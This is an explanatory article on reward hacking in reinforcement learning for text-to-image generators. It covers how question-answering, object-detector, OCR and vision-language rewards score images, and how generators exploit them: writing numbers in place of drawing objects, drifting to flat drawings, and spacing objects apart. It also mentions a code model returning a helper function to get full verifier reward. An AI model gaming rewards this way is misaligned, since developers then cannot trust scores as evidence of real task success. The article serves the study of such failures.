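# How image generators exploit question-answering, detector, text-reading and vision-language rewards for following prompts

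## What does it mean to exploit a prompt-faithfulness reward?

Text-to-image generators turn a written prompt into a picture. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained one to draw a given number of animals. They scored each picture by how well another model's description of it matched the prompt. The generator learned to write the number on the picture instead of drawing that many animals. For example, one image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

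The researchers wanted the right number of animals, but the reward they could compute was the similarity between the prompt and a caption from LLaVA, a vision-language model (one that takes in images and text together), and LLaVA misread the writing as the count. A proxy reward is a score that stands in for the real aim during training. The aim here is prompt faithfulness, which is how far an image shows the objects, counts, colours, positions and text specified in its prompt. Training on proxy rewards has spread quickly. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 around a single method, Flow-GRPO, in images, video, speech and other media.

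### How a generator makes an image and learns from a score

Most current generators start with random noise and remove it in steps. To train a diffusion model, developers gradually add noise to real images and teach a neural network to reverse each addition. The network can then turn pure noise into a new picture over some tens of steps, guided by the prompt. To train a flow model, developers blend real images with noise in varying proportions and teach the network to predict the direction of the straight line from noise to image. The model then follows those predictions from noise to a new picture.

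Neither kind of training checks whether an image generated for the prompt "four giraffes" contains four giraffes. Reinforcement learning, in which the generator makes images and learns from their scores, adds that check. Black and colleagues treat image generation as a series of decisions. At each step, the generator takes the prompt and a partly denoised image and produces a slightly cleaner one. The generator is called the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible next step. It receives a single score after the last step, based only on the finished image.

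*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied to flow models a training loop first used on language models. The policy makes a group of 24 images for one prompt, and the reward function scores each image. The algorithm calculates each image's advantage by subtracting the group's average from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the network to make the steps that produced above-average images more likely and the steps that produced below-average images less likely, with a cap on how much one update can change those probabilities. The loop then repeats with images from the updated policy.

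A flow model must first be altered, because it ordinarily follows a fixed path from its starting noise and so makes no random choices along the way that training could make more likely. Liu and colleagues add fresh noise at every step, in a way that keeps the overall distribution of images the same. They also cut the number of steps during training from 40 to 10, which makes the images rougher but still usable, since they only need to be ranked.

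Suppose that 23 of the 24 images in a group fail a pass/fail check and one passes. The one success gets an advantage of nearly +5, while each failure gets about −0.2. This pushes the policy strongly towards whatever the successful image did, regardless of why it passed. The policy gets better at counting if that image showed six turtles, but better at lettering if it showed a misspelt "six". If all 24 images score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

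Written as a formula, the usual objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, c) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

where c is a prompt, x the finished image, r the proxy reward, π_θ the policy and π_ref the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before reinforcement learning. The first term is the average score over prompts and over the images that the policy makes for them. On its own it favours anything that scores well. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another: it is zero while the policy matches the reference model, and it grows as the policy comes to favour images that the reference model would seldom produce. The number β sets the price of that movement.

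In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) studied this penalty for text-to-image diffusion models. They worried that a policy might overfit to the reward and lose the skill of the original generator. Nobody can directly compute the divergence between the two models' finished images, so they penalize the sum of the divergences at each denoising step. They prove that this sum is never smaller than the divergence it replaces. In a flow model, the penalty at each step reduces to the squared distance between the directions the two networks predict.

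Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open flow model, with and without the penalty on GenEval, a benchmark of short object prompts scored by an object detector. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% in both cases, so the reward alone would not distinguish the two policies. But a separate model rated image quality at 4.07 for the original generator, 4.01 for the policy trained with the penalty (β = 0.04) and 2.77 for the one trained without it.

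The penalty does not measure the number of giraffes or the quality of the picture, however. It measures distance from the original model, so it also penalises a policy that learns to count properly. Black and colleagues left it out and picked, by eye, the last version of each model before its images began to deteriorate. They cited evidence from language models that a KL penalty may do little more than stopping early would. Liu and colleagues disagree because, in their training curves, the penalised policy reached the same reward more slowly but kept its image quality. Their evidence is more direct because it comes from image generators, though they also report that some prompts still produced reward hacking with the penalty in place.

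### Why prompt faithfulness attracted automatic checks

The training loop needs scores faster than any panel of people could supply them. A four-hour run by Black and colleagues used about 50,000 images. A program therefore has to do the grading, and prompt faithfulness looks like the part that a program can grade.

A prompt for four giraffes, a bench to the left of a bear, or a sign with a particular word on it has a right answer. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a benchmark based on this observation. Its prompts come from templates that combine 80 everyday object types with 11 colours, four relative positions and the numbers two to four, so the correct contents of every image are known in advance. Earlier automatic measures gave a single score for overall quality or match to the prompt, which did not show which part of a request had failed.

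Beauty has no correct answer to check against, so developers who want to reward it train a model on people's choices between pairs of images and use the model's prediction as the score. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, did this with about 5 million votes and found that the votes carry little information about whether every requested object is present. When they trained FLUX.2-dev, a recent open generator, on predicted preference alone, it sometimes left out things the prompt had asked for. This gives developers a second reason to want explicit checks, even when they also use preference scores.

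Liu and colleagues call the GenEval and text-rendering rewards "verifiable", a word that researchers on language models use for mathematics answers and software tests. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* that image rewards are often not verifiable. Both are partly right. The target is exact, such as four objects or a certain string of letters, but checking whether an image meets it is error-prone. A program that checks sums receives the answer as symbols, whereas an image checker has to work out what the picture contains from pixels, using a neural network that makes mistakes. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, GenEval agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, and the annotators agreed with one another on 88%. That is a good result for a benchmark, but it still leaves many mistakes that a policy could find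 and exploit over thousands of attempts.

The checks in use are of four types. A question-answering (VQA) reward is based on a model's answers to questions about the image, or on the probability the model assigns to "yes". A detector reward applies rules to the objects a detection model finds. An OCR reward compares the text a recognition model extracts from the image with the text requested in the prompt. A vision-language judge is a large model that takes the image and text and returns a verdict, score or preference, often by answering a checklist of yes/no questions written for that prompt.

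These rewards are in current use. *Lance* (2026) describes an image model whose reinforcement learning stage uses 20,000 prompts and a reward from PaddleOCR, an open text reader. *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026) averages a PaddleOCR reward with a detector reward. Ban and colleagues use a checklist of 182,000 questions for 10,000 prompts. When they train a second generator, Ideogram 4, they add an OCR reward because post-training could badly damage the text it renders.

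### Errors, omissions and exploitation

Exploitation, or reward hacking, occurs when the proxy reward rises but what it was meant to measure or protect stays the same or gets worse. In the eight turtles example, the reward failed to measure correctness, because the score went up while the count was still wrong. The unpenalised GenEval policy matched its prompts more often, but its pictures were worse, so the reward failed to protect image quality.

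Formal definitions are stricter. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies that it and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Over the set of all possible policies, nearly every useful proxy is hackable by this definition, so it can warn a developer of the risk but cannot identify a case of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy, which for an image generator would be the reference model. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's ordinary outputs. Reward hacking has happened when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's.

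This explains how a sensible check can become unreliable during training. Its correlation with the true reward holds for ordinary images, and training moves the generator away from producing them. The definition is hard to apply because it requires a single true reward. If a generator gets better at producing the right number of objects but its images look worse, whether it has improved overall depends on how much the user cares about each. Studies of image generators therefore usually report faithfulness and quality separately.

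Three different faults often go under the name of reward hacking.

**The check is wrong about an image.** This can happen without any training. *EPIC* (2026) presents a method for steering generators at the time of use. GPT-5.5 audited 227 of its images that GenEval had marked as failures and judged 190 to be correct. The auditor is itself a model, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution, but Ghosh and colleagues had already listed conditions under which their check misfires: objects with holes in them, overlapping objects of the same type, and clip art. The errors in *EPIC* are wrongful rejections. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of automatic checkers in general, ties reward hacking more closely to wrongful acceptances, because they let a policy collect the reward without doing the task. Wrongful rejections can still do harm, because a detector that fails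 on overlapping giraffes gives the policy a reason to space them out.

**A reward can correctly check whether an image follows the prompt but cover only part of what people want.** Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one visibly distorted image made for the same prompt. A reward built on the detector Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Those equal scores may be correct, since a warped handbag to the left of a toaster still satisfies a prompt for a handbag to the left of a toaster. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression, meaning that a score has far fewer dimensions than the thing it summarises, so many different outputs get the same score.

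The same fault appears even when the checker is very rigorous. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model had to write programs that a formal verifier would accept. One specification included a helper function that already computed the answer, so the model could earn full reward by returning that helper. The verifier worked correctly, but the specification required too little.

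Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms. If the robot is rewarded for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, ignoring the kitchen does not harm its ranking of the options. If it is rewarded for the attic alone, it will prefer a clean attic to a clean kitchen and bedroom. Roughly, a proxy can leave things out as long as everything it omits matters less, taken together, than any single thing it includes. A detector reward for images falls far short of that standard because it omits sharpness, anatomy, lighting and style, and few people would give up all four for a correctly placed object.

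**The policy has learned to seek out the gap.** Here the fault comes from how training has changed the generator, and it appears as a trend. *GDRO* (2026) reports that FLUX.1, an earlier open generator, produced images with giant lettering and much less detail when Flow-GRPO pushed its OCR reward to 0.95. It produced almost flat drawings when pushed to 0.89 on GenEval. A generator that may have made an occasional flat drawing before this training makes them consistently afterward. "Seek" doesn't imply that the policy intends anything or knows how the check works. As *Before the Model Learns the Bug* points out, a policy needs only repeated feedback from the reward, which the loop described above supplies with every group of images.

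A generator can exploit either an error in the judge's answers or an omission from what the reward measures. The turtle lettering earned reward through an error, because LLaVA mistook writing for the right number of turtles. With the giant lettering, the words were probably legible, but the reward omitted the rest of the picture. A more accurate judge might have caught the turtle error, but it would not have prevented the giant lettering unless someone had also asked it about the rest of the picture.

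A change in the images does not prove exploitation. In another experiment, Black and colleagues trained their generator on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The pictures came to match the prompts much better, but nearly all of them also became cartoons, which the prompts had not asked for. The researchers offer two explanations. Animals on bicycles may be more common in drawings than in photographs, which would make cartoons the generator's best way to match the prompts. Or LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily, in which case the generator had adapted to its grader. The experiment could not show whether the cartoons were a side effect of learning the task, as in the first explanation, or a mild case of exploitation, as in the second.

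## How does each kind of check turn an image into a score?

Black and colleagues could not tell whether their cartoon animals were easier to draw correctly or just easier for LLaVA to recognise. To answer that kind of question, we first need to know what raises the grader's score, because the image generator learns only from that score. Two versions of the same check can score an image differently. For the prompt "four giraffes", GenEval's original rule gives a picture of five giraffes 0, while the rule that Liu and colleagues used in training gives it 0.75.

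### Question answering

Before 2023, many researchers measured prompt faithfulness with CLIPScore. CLIP is a model that converts an image and a text into two lists of numbers, and CLIPScore measures how similar the lists are. CLIP handles sentence structure badly. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that it can confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse".

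*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the comparison with a set of questions about the image. The language model GPT-3 first lists the elements of the prompt. For "a photo of three dogs", these are "photo", "three" and "dogs". GPT-3 then writes two questions for each element: a yes-or-no question, whose answer should be "yes" if the image matches the prompt, and a multiple-choice question. For "three", the questions are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with the options 1, 2, 3 and 4.

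Some of these questions are bad, so a second language model answers each one from the prompt alone, and the system drops any question on which the two models disagree. When Hu and colleagues checked 1,000 of the surviving questions by hand, they found only 7 unreasonable. A visual question-answering model then answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share it gets right:

faithfulness = (1/N) · Σ 1[answer from the image = expected answer]

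Here N is the number of questions, and the term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose all six questions about the three dogs pass the filter, and the generator draws two dogs. A model that identifies the image's contents correctly will give the expected answers to the four questions about "photo" and "dogs" but not to the two about "three", so the image scores 0.67. An image of four dogs gets the same score. An image of three dogs with fused legs scores 1, because none of the questions is about legs.

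In 2023, TIFA was a clear improvement over CLIPScore. Hu and colleagues asked people to rate 800 generated images from 1 to 5 for how well they matched their prompts. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.60 with TIFA and 0.33 with CLIPScore (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Raters were told to focus on faithfulness and not on image quality, so the correlation is little evidence of whether a high-scoring image looks good. Hu and colleagues also suggested that TIFA, at about 1.6 seconds per image, was fast enough to use in reinforcement learning.

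Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* that some generated questions covered two things at once and others repeated each other, which gave part of the prompt extra weight. The answers could also contradict each other. A model might answer that an image contained no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle was blue, giving the image credit for the colour of a missing object.

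One question-answering method uses a language model to split the prompt into the smallest facts that can be checked against an image. "A blue motorcycle" becomes "there is a motorcycle" and "the motorcycle is blue". The language model writes one yes/no question for each fact and records which questions depend on which. If the answer to "is there a motorcycle?" is no, the system skips the question about its colour.

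When PaLI, a large Google model, answered the questions, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with people's ratings. TIFA's questions reached 0.43 with the same model. These figures are hard to compare across papers. Cho and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.35 using TIFA's questions and its recommended answering model, compared with 0.60 in the original paper. Both studies used images from the same five generators for the same 160 prompts, but different sets of human ratings.

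Even with better questions, PaLI still made mistakes. Its answers matched people's on 73.8% of questions overall, but about 40% of its counts were wrong. When asked what a piece of text said, it almost always answered "yes" as long as the image contained some text. On prompts that asked for written words, three generators scored between 84 and 87 out of 100 based on PaLI's answers, but only between 51 and 56 based on people's answers to the same questions.

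Even so, PaLI's overall scores ranked the three generators much as people did. That may be enough for a benchmark, which compares averages over many images. A reward must also be accurate on individual images, because each training update depends on which ones scored well. If a model answers "yes" to any lettering, the policy gets no extra reward for spelling correctly.

Lin and colleagues dropped the list of questions altogether. They found that splitting a complicated prompt could produce nonsense. For "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", one generated question was "is the someone talking angrily?" Their measure, VQAScore, puts the whole prompt into a single question:

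Does this figure show "{text}"? Please answer yes or no.

The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes", so it can take any value between 0 and 1. This probability gives more information than the answer alone. In one test, LLaVA-1.5, an open model, said "yes" to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was "no". A model with that habit can still assign a lower probability to "yes" when the image is wrong.

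VQAScore agreed well with people's judgments in 2024. On Winoground, a test of matching two similar captions to two images, it got 46% of the groups fully right with the researchers' own question-answering model, compared with 8% for CLIPScore and 86% for people. *DEPICT* (2026) includes a question nearly identical to VQAScore's in its score, along with generated questions that a model answers once from the image and once from the prompt.

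The single question also has drawbacks. A score of 0.6 does not show whether the phone, the anger or the second person lowered it. Lin and colleagues also state that VQAScore does not evaluate aesthetics.

Using the probability of "yes" as the score causes another problem only in training, because the loop measures each image's advantage relative to the spread of scores in its group. Suppose all 24 images in a group satisfy the prompt, and the answering model gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 for half of them and 0.96 for the rest. The advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for scores of 0.8 and 0.2. Training therefore keeps pushing the policy towards whatever makes the answering model slightly more confident, whether or not that is related to the prompt. A pass/fail check would give all 24 images the same score, so the group would not change the policy.

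### Object detection

GenEval replaces the open-ended question with measurements. Its prompts follow templates, so no language model is needed to interpret them. They cover six tasks: one object, two objects, a specified number of objects, a coloured object, two objects in a given relative position, and two objects with different colours.

The detector, Mask2Former, draws a box and an outline around each object it finds and attaches a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. Ghosh and colleagues keep detections above 0.3 for most tasks. For counting they raise the threshold to 0.9, because the detector tends to add many low-confidence boxes when an image contains several objects of one type. Rules then depend on the task:

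- For one or two objects, the image passes if the requested types are present.
- For counting, the number of detections must equal the number in the prompt.
- For position, the program compares the centres of the two boxes. The centres must also be a minimum distance apart, which depends on the size of the boxes, because generators often draw objects that overlap.
- For colour, the program crops the image to the object and paints everything outside its outline grey. CLIP then picks the best match among 11 descriptions such as "a photo of a red bench".

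An image scores 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The benchmark averages these scores within each task and then across the six tasks.

These rules explain the failures that Ghosh and colleagues listed. When two giraffes overlap, the detector may merge their boxes and count one. When an object has a hole, the outline may include the background behind it, and CLIP then assigns the wrong colour. The counting threshold can also cause a miscount. An image with four clear giraffes and a fifth detected at 0.8 confidence passes a prompt for four, even though a person would count five.

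The score measures only a small part of what is in the image. The position rule compares two points on a flat image, so it ignores whether the bench and the bear stand on the same ground, have believable sizes or belong to the same scene. The colour rule deliberately removes the object's surroundings. A distorted object loses credit only if the detector can no longer recognise it.

In the 2023 study, GenEval agreed with people 83% of the time, only slightly more than the 80% that CLIPScore reached with a separately tuned cut-off for each task. GenEval's advantage came from the harder tasks, such as counting, where it was 22 points ahead. CLIPScore did slightly better on single objects and colours. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. These figures are for 2023 generators, and Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *UniEvo-VL* that the benchmark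 has since suffered from saturation and evaluator drift.

Pass/fail scores are awkward for training because they treat every failure alike. If a generator draws one giraffe in half its attempts and three in the other half, every image earns 0 and the policy learns nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. Their counting reward is

r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

where N_gen is the number of objects detected and N_ref the number requested. For "four giraffes", the two rules give these scores:

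| Giraffes detected | Pass/fail score | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.5 |

The graded reward scores an image with three giraffes higher than an image with one. It gives three giraffes the same score as five, and none the same score as eight. The formula as printed has no lower limit, so images with more than eight giraffes get negative scores.

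Images can also earn partial credit on prompts about colour and position. *DualHeads* (Zhu, Tsonis and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule in the training code that Liu and colleagues released. Each requested object earns credit for its count by the formula above. It earns further credit for its colour or position only if the count is exactly right, and the reward is the average of these credits. For "a red apple and a green cup", an image with one green apple and one red cup gets both counts right and both colours wrong, so it earns 0.5.

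Partial credit also changes which images score well. In the original benchmark, a prompt for an apple and a cup requires only that both be present, so a second cup doesn't lower the score. Under the graded rule, two cups instead of one earn 1 − |2 − 1|/1 = 0 for that object. An apple and a cup on a bare table are therefore safer than a busy kitchen with several cups, even though the kitchen is a natural setting for the prompt.

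### Text reading

An OCR reward avoids PaLI's tendency to answer "yes" for any lettering, because the OCR program has to output the text it finds in the image.

Liu and colleagues used prompts of the form "a sign that says" followed by the target text in quotation marks. Their reward is

r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

where N_ref is the number of characters in the target. N_e is the edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the text read from the image into the target. If the target is SPEED and the program reads SPED, one inserted letter repairs it, and the image earns 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

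Wu and colleagues report that the reference code for this reward follows a different rule from the formula in the paper. If the target appears anywhere in the text that the program read, the image gets full marks. The code falls back on edit distance only when the target is missing. Zhu and colleagues trained their generator with this second rule. The two versions agree on simple spelling mistakes but disagree sharply about extra text:

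| Text read (target: SPEED) | Edits needed | Edit distance only | Full marks if target appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SPED | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| SPEDSPED | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| SPEDSPEED | 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| SPEEDSPEED | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| SPEEDLIMIT | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| no text | 5 | 0 | 0 |

There is a reasonable case for each rule. Edit distance alone gives a road sign reading "SPEED LIMIT" the same score as a blank sign, even though the requested word is there and spelt correctly. It also lowers the score for incidental lettering, such as a shop name in the background. The substring rule avoids both problems, but it doesn't penalise a generator for writing the word several times, and each additional copy is another chance to get one of them right.

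Neither version accounts for meaning. If the target is NO ENTRY and the sign reads ENTRY, two of the target's seven letters (not counting the space) are missing, so the image scores 0.71 even though the sign means the opposite. If the target is ENTRY and the sign reads NO ENTRY, the substring rule gives the image full marks. The penalty for an error also shrinks as the target gets longer. One wrong letter lowers the score by 0.2 in a five-letter word but by only 0.05 in a twenty-letter phrase, even if it turns "now" into "not".

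The steps before the comparison create other blind spots. In the version that Zhu and colleagues describe, the target is the first quoted phrase in the prompt, so a second quoted phrase has no effect on the reward. The text reader, PaddleOCR, returns the pieces of text it finds, and the program joins them into one string, removes the spaces and converts everything to lower case. This discards the position of each piece, so SP on one wall and EED on another can get full marks if PaddleOCR returns them in that order. A caption floating in the sky can also get full marks, because the reward does not check for the sign requested in the prompt.

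Any mistake the text-reading model makes also affects the score. If PaddleOCR reads badly formed letters as SPEED, the image scores 1 even if a person could not read them. Liu and colleagues also use the reward as their measure of text accuracy, so the rise they report from 59% to 92% is a rise in the reward itself. A separate check would have to show how much of that rise people can see.

### Vision-language judges

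A vision-language judge can do any of these jobs, because the developer can ask it to count, read, compare or give an opinion. Such judges overlap with the question-answering models above, and VQAScore can run on either. To turn the judge's output into a number, developers commonly ask for a rating, read the probability of an answer, or count the checklist items the judge marks as passed.

Wu and colleagues used all three on the same generator, but only for evaluation. For the direct rating, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the image and prompt and asked it to score "compositional fidelity" as a whole number from 0 to 10, with a short explanation. This is easy to do for any prompt. But how much a missing object counts compared with a wrong colour is left to the model and cannot be worked out from the score. With only eleven possible scores, many of the 24 images in a training group are also likely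 to tie.

Early evidence favoured probabilities over ratings. In a 2024 comparison by Lin and colleagues, two methods that asked GPT-4V for a score agreed with people on 64% of comparisons between images. VQAScore, which uses a probability, reached 71% with the researchers' own model and 66% with LLaVA-1.5, a much smaller model than GPT-4V was thought to be. Current models are far stronger than those tested, but the results show that the way of extracting a score can matter as much as the model behind it.

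Wu and colleagues used Soft-TIFA, the probability-based scoring method of a newer benchmark called GenEval2. Each GenEval2 prompt combines three to ten requirements, and each requirement has its own question. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, gives the probability of the expected answer to each question. Soft-TIFA then averages these probabilities with either an arithmetic or a geometric mean. One very low probability reduces the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean.

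If a judge gives three of a prompt's four requirements a 95% probability of being met and the fourth 5%, the arithmetic mean is 0.73 and the geometric mean is 0.46. Raising the fourth probability from 5% to 10% increases the arithmetic mean by about 0.01 and the geometric mean by about 0.09. A policy trained on the arithmetic mean would gain just as much from raising one of the other probabilities by the same amount, even though that probability is already near 100%. The geometric mean puts most of the incentive on the requirement the image is still failing.

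With a checklist, a model gives a verdict on each requirement. Wu and colleagues sent Gemini all the checks for an image in one request and required it to mark each as "pass", "fail" or "uncertain" and describe the visible evidence. Uncertain items earned no credit. The simplest and usual checklist reward is the share of items passed. A stricter version gives 1 only if every item passes, and 0 otherwise. An image that passes nine of ten items therefore scores 0.9 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

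The scoring method has a large effect on how good a generator appears. On GenEval2, before any further training, the open generator Qwen-Image-2512 passed about 82% of the individual checks judged by Gemini. Gemini also gave it an overall rating of about 6.2 out of 10, while its Soft-TIFA score, a geometric mean computed with Qwen3-VL, was about 33 out of 100. Part of the gap may come from the use of different judges, but much of it comes from how the scores are calculated, since prompts with up to ten requirements give a generator many chances to fail one.

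With the lenient share, the policy can learn from almost every image during training, but it can also make up for failing one requirement by meeting another. On a ten-item checklist, leaving out a difficult object lowers the score by only 0.1 if no other item depends on it. The strict rule prevents this, but it leaves many groups in which every image scores 0.

Checklists make the judge's decisions easier to inspect, and developers also use them as a safeguard against exploitation. Ban and colleagues' checklists average about 18 questions per prompt, far more than GenEval's rules check, but an image can satisfy every question and still have a flaw that none of them mentions. Wu and colleagues therefore had Gemini rate overall image quality separately. On GenEval, one version of their trained generator passed slightly more of the checks than another (97.4% against 96.9%) but received a slightly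 lower quality rating (8.71 against 8.79). The differences are small, but a developer who looked only at the checklist would have picked the version with the lower quality rating.

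## What do image generators learn when an object detector gives the reward?

When an object detector gives the reward, generators learn to draw the requested objects in the requested numbers, colours and positions. Many also stop drawing almost anything else. Wu and colleagues found only a slight conflict between passing GenEval's checks and looking good, but the conflict can be much larger in generators trained directly on the detector's score.

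### Stable Diffusion with and without a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues made their training prompts with GenEval's own templates and removed any that matched a benchmark prompt, even if the objects were in a different order. They used more prompts for the tasks the original generator did badly. For every seven prompts about position, there were five about counting, three with two differently coloured objects, one with a single coloured object and one with two objects of no specified colour.

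Accuracy improved most on the tasks where it started lowest. It rose from 24% to 99% on position, from 50% to 95% on counting, and from 52% to 86% on two differently coloured objects.

The researchers checked how the pictures had changed by generating images for DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts, and scoring them with five models not used in the reward. DeQA rates distortions and damaged texture. The aesthetic score predicts how attractive an image is. ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward predict which images people would prefer.

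| Measure | Original generator | Trained with KL penalty | Trained without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval accuracy | 63% | 95% | 95% |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.39 | 5.25 | 4.93 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 22.37 | 21.16 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.51 | 2.94 |

Without the penalty, all five quality and preference scores fell. With it, the two appearance scores fell slightly and the three preference scores rose. ImageReward also measures how well an image matches its prompt, so it may have risen because the policy got better at following prompts in general.

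Wang and Yu (2025) found much the same in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, where they repeated both runs while testing a new way to add noise during training. With the original method, they reached 95% on GenEval without the penalty and 97% with it, so the penalty did not lower accuracy. They report that omitting the penalty led to serious degradation or collapse under both methods, although they give no quality scores for these runs.

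Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained two generators without the penalty in *GRPO-Guard*. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 0.63 to 0.94 on GenEval, while its ImageReward score fell from 1.06 to 0.85. FLUX.1-dev, trained with a closely related algorithm called DanceGRPO, rose from 0.63 to 0.80 on GenEval, while its ImageReward score fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Wang and colleagues also showed people 100 pairs of images from GenEval training. The raters clearly preferred the image quality of a modified algorithm to that of the standard one. This test compared two trained generators with each other, so it doesn't show how far either had fallen below the original.

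A generator can reach a high GenEval score without making worse pictures, even though the detector reward allows plain or damaged ones. In *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026) reached 97% with a different training algorithm that also keeps the policy close to the reference model. DeQA barely changed, from 4.08 to 4.09, and ImageReward rose from 0.82 to 1.19.

The same study shows that a developer who checked only DeQA scores could easily miss the damage. Bergmeister and colleagues also used an algorithm called DiffusionNFT to train a policy that reached 95% on GenEval. Its DeQA score was 4.10, slightly above the original generator's, but its ImageReward score fell from 0.82 to 0.30. Part of that fall may come from sampling without classifier-free guidance, a setting that strengthens the prompt's influence on the image. The researchers turned guidance off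 for this policy because it lowered the GenEval score.

### How FLUX.1's pictures became flat drawings

*GDRO* tracked FLUX.1-dev through a long Flow-GRPO run on the GenEval reward. It used UnifiedReward to rate the images from 1 to 5 for alignment with the prompt, coherence and style.

| Stage of training | GenEval | Alignment | Coherence | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.62 | 3.30 | 3.62 | 3.24 |
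| After 680 steps | 0.85 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.11 |
| After 920 steps | 0.89 | 3.45 | 3.51 | 3.09 |

At 0.85, the sample images had lost most of their detail. At 0.89, many were close to flat drawings, with plain backgrounds and objects out of proportion to each other. Coherence and style fell throughout, but alignment kept rising.

Alignment rose because a plain picture can include almost everything a GenEval prompt mentions. For example, the prompt "a photo of a laptop below a sports ball" does not mention a desk, a room or lighting, so a generator can stop drawing them and still match it. The text-rendering prompts describe whole scenes, and the alignment score eventually fell in the experiment that used them.

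GenEval prompts also specify a photo. TIFA would generate a question about the word "photo", but GenEval has no rule for it. UnifiedReward's alignment score either did not penalize the loss or penalized it too little to outweigh the gain from better objects. On these prompts, a rising alignment score is weak evidence that the picture as a whole is still good.

The falls in coherence and style are also surprisingly small for such a visible change: 0.11 and 0.15 on a five-point scale. *GDRO* therefore combines them with the reward in a corrected score:

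corrected score = r · (u − 3) + 0.2

Here r is the GenEval score and u is the average of coherence and style. The corrected score rises from 0.465 at the start to 0.476 after 680 steps, then drops to 0.464 after 920. By this measure, the loss of quality cancelled the entire gain in GenEval.

That conclusion depends heavily on the 3 in the formula. The average of coherence and style fell by only 4%, from 3.43 to 3.30, but after subtracting 3, the remainder fell by 31%. With a different constant, the corrected score could have shown a large net improvement. The score is a reasonable warning that quality is falling, but a developer can't use it to decide how much quality a gain in accuracy is worth.

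*GDRO* had human raters judge only the text-rendering images, so its evidence on GenEval consists of sample pictures and UnifiedReward's ratings. The paper also does not report the strength of the KL penalty in its Flow-GRPO run. The flat drawings may have appeared despite a penalty or because there was none.

### Which rules favour plain, separated objects?

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) studies the policies that Liu and colleagues released. Zhang and Liu generated 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 official prompts, none of which the policies had seen in training.

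Even the policy trained with the KL penalty, whose DrawBench scores held up well, took shortcuts on position prompts. In the examples shown, it placed the two objects apart on a plain background and used nearly the same composition every time. DrawBench prompts are much more varied than GenEval's, so good DrawBench scores do not show that the policy still makes rich pictures for GenEval prompts.

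None of these studies tested whether changing a single rule of the detector reward would remove a particular shortcut, so the links between shortcuts and rules are partly inferred. Some links are much better supported than others.

The link is strongest for separated objects. On position prompts, the reward depends on whether the detector finds each object exactly once and then on where it finds them. Zhang and Liu worked out the possible scores from the released code and counted how often each occurred:

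| What the detector finds | Reward | Original generator | Trained with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects once, arranged as asked | 1 | 15.7% | 94.3% |
| Both objects once, arranged differently | 0.75 | 24.3% | 1.6% |
| One object missing or duplicated | 0.33 | 38.3% | 3.6% |
| Two or more counting errors | 0 or less | 21.7% | 0.5% |

An image gains more reward when the detector finds each object exactly once than when the objects are arranged correctly. The reward rises by 0.42 when a missing object becomes detectable, and by only another 0.25 when the two objects are in the right places. Images therefore lose a lot of reward when objects hide or overlap each other.

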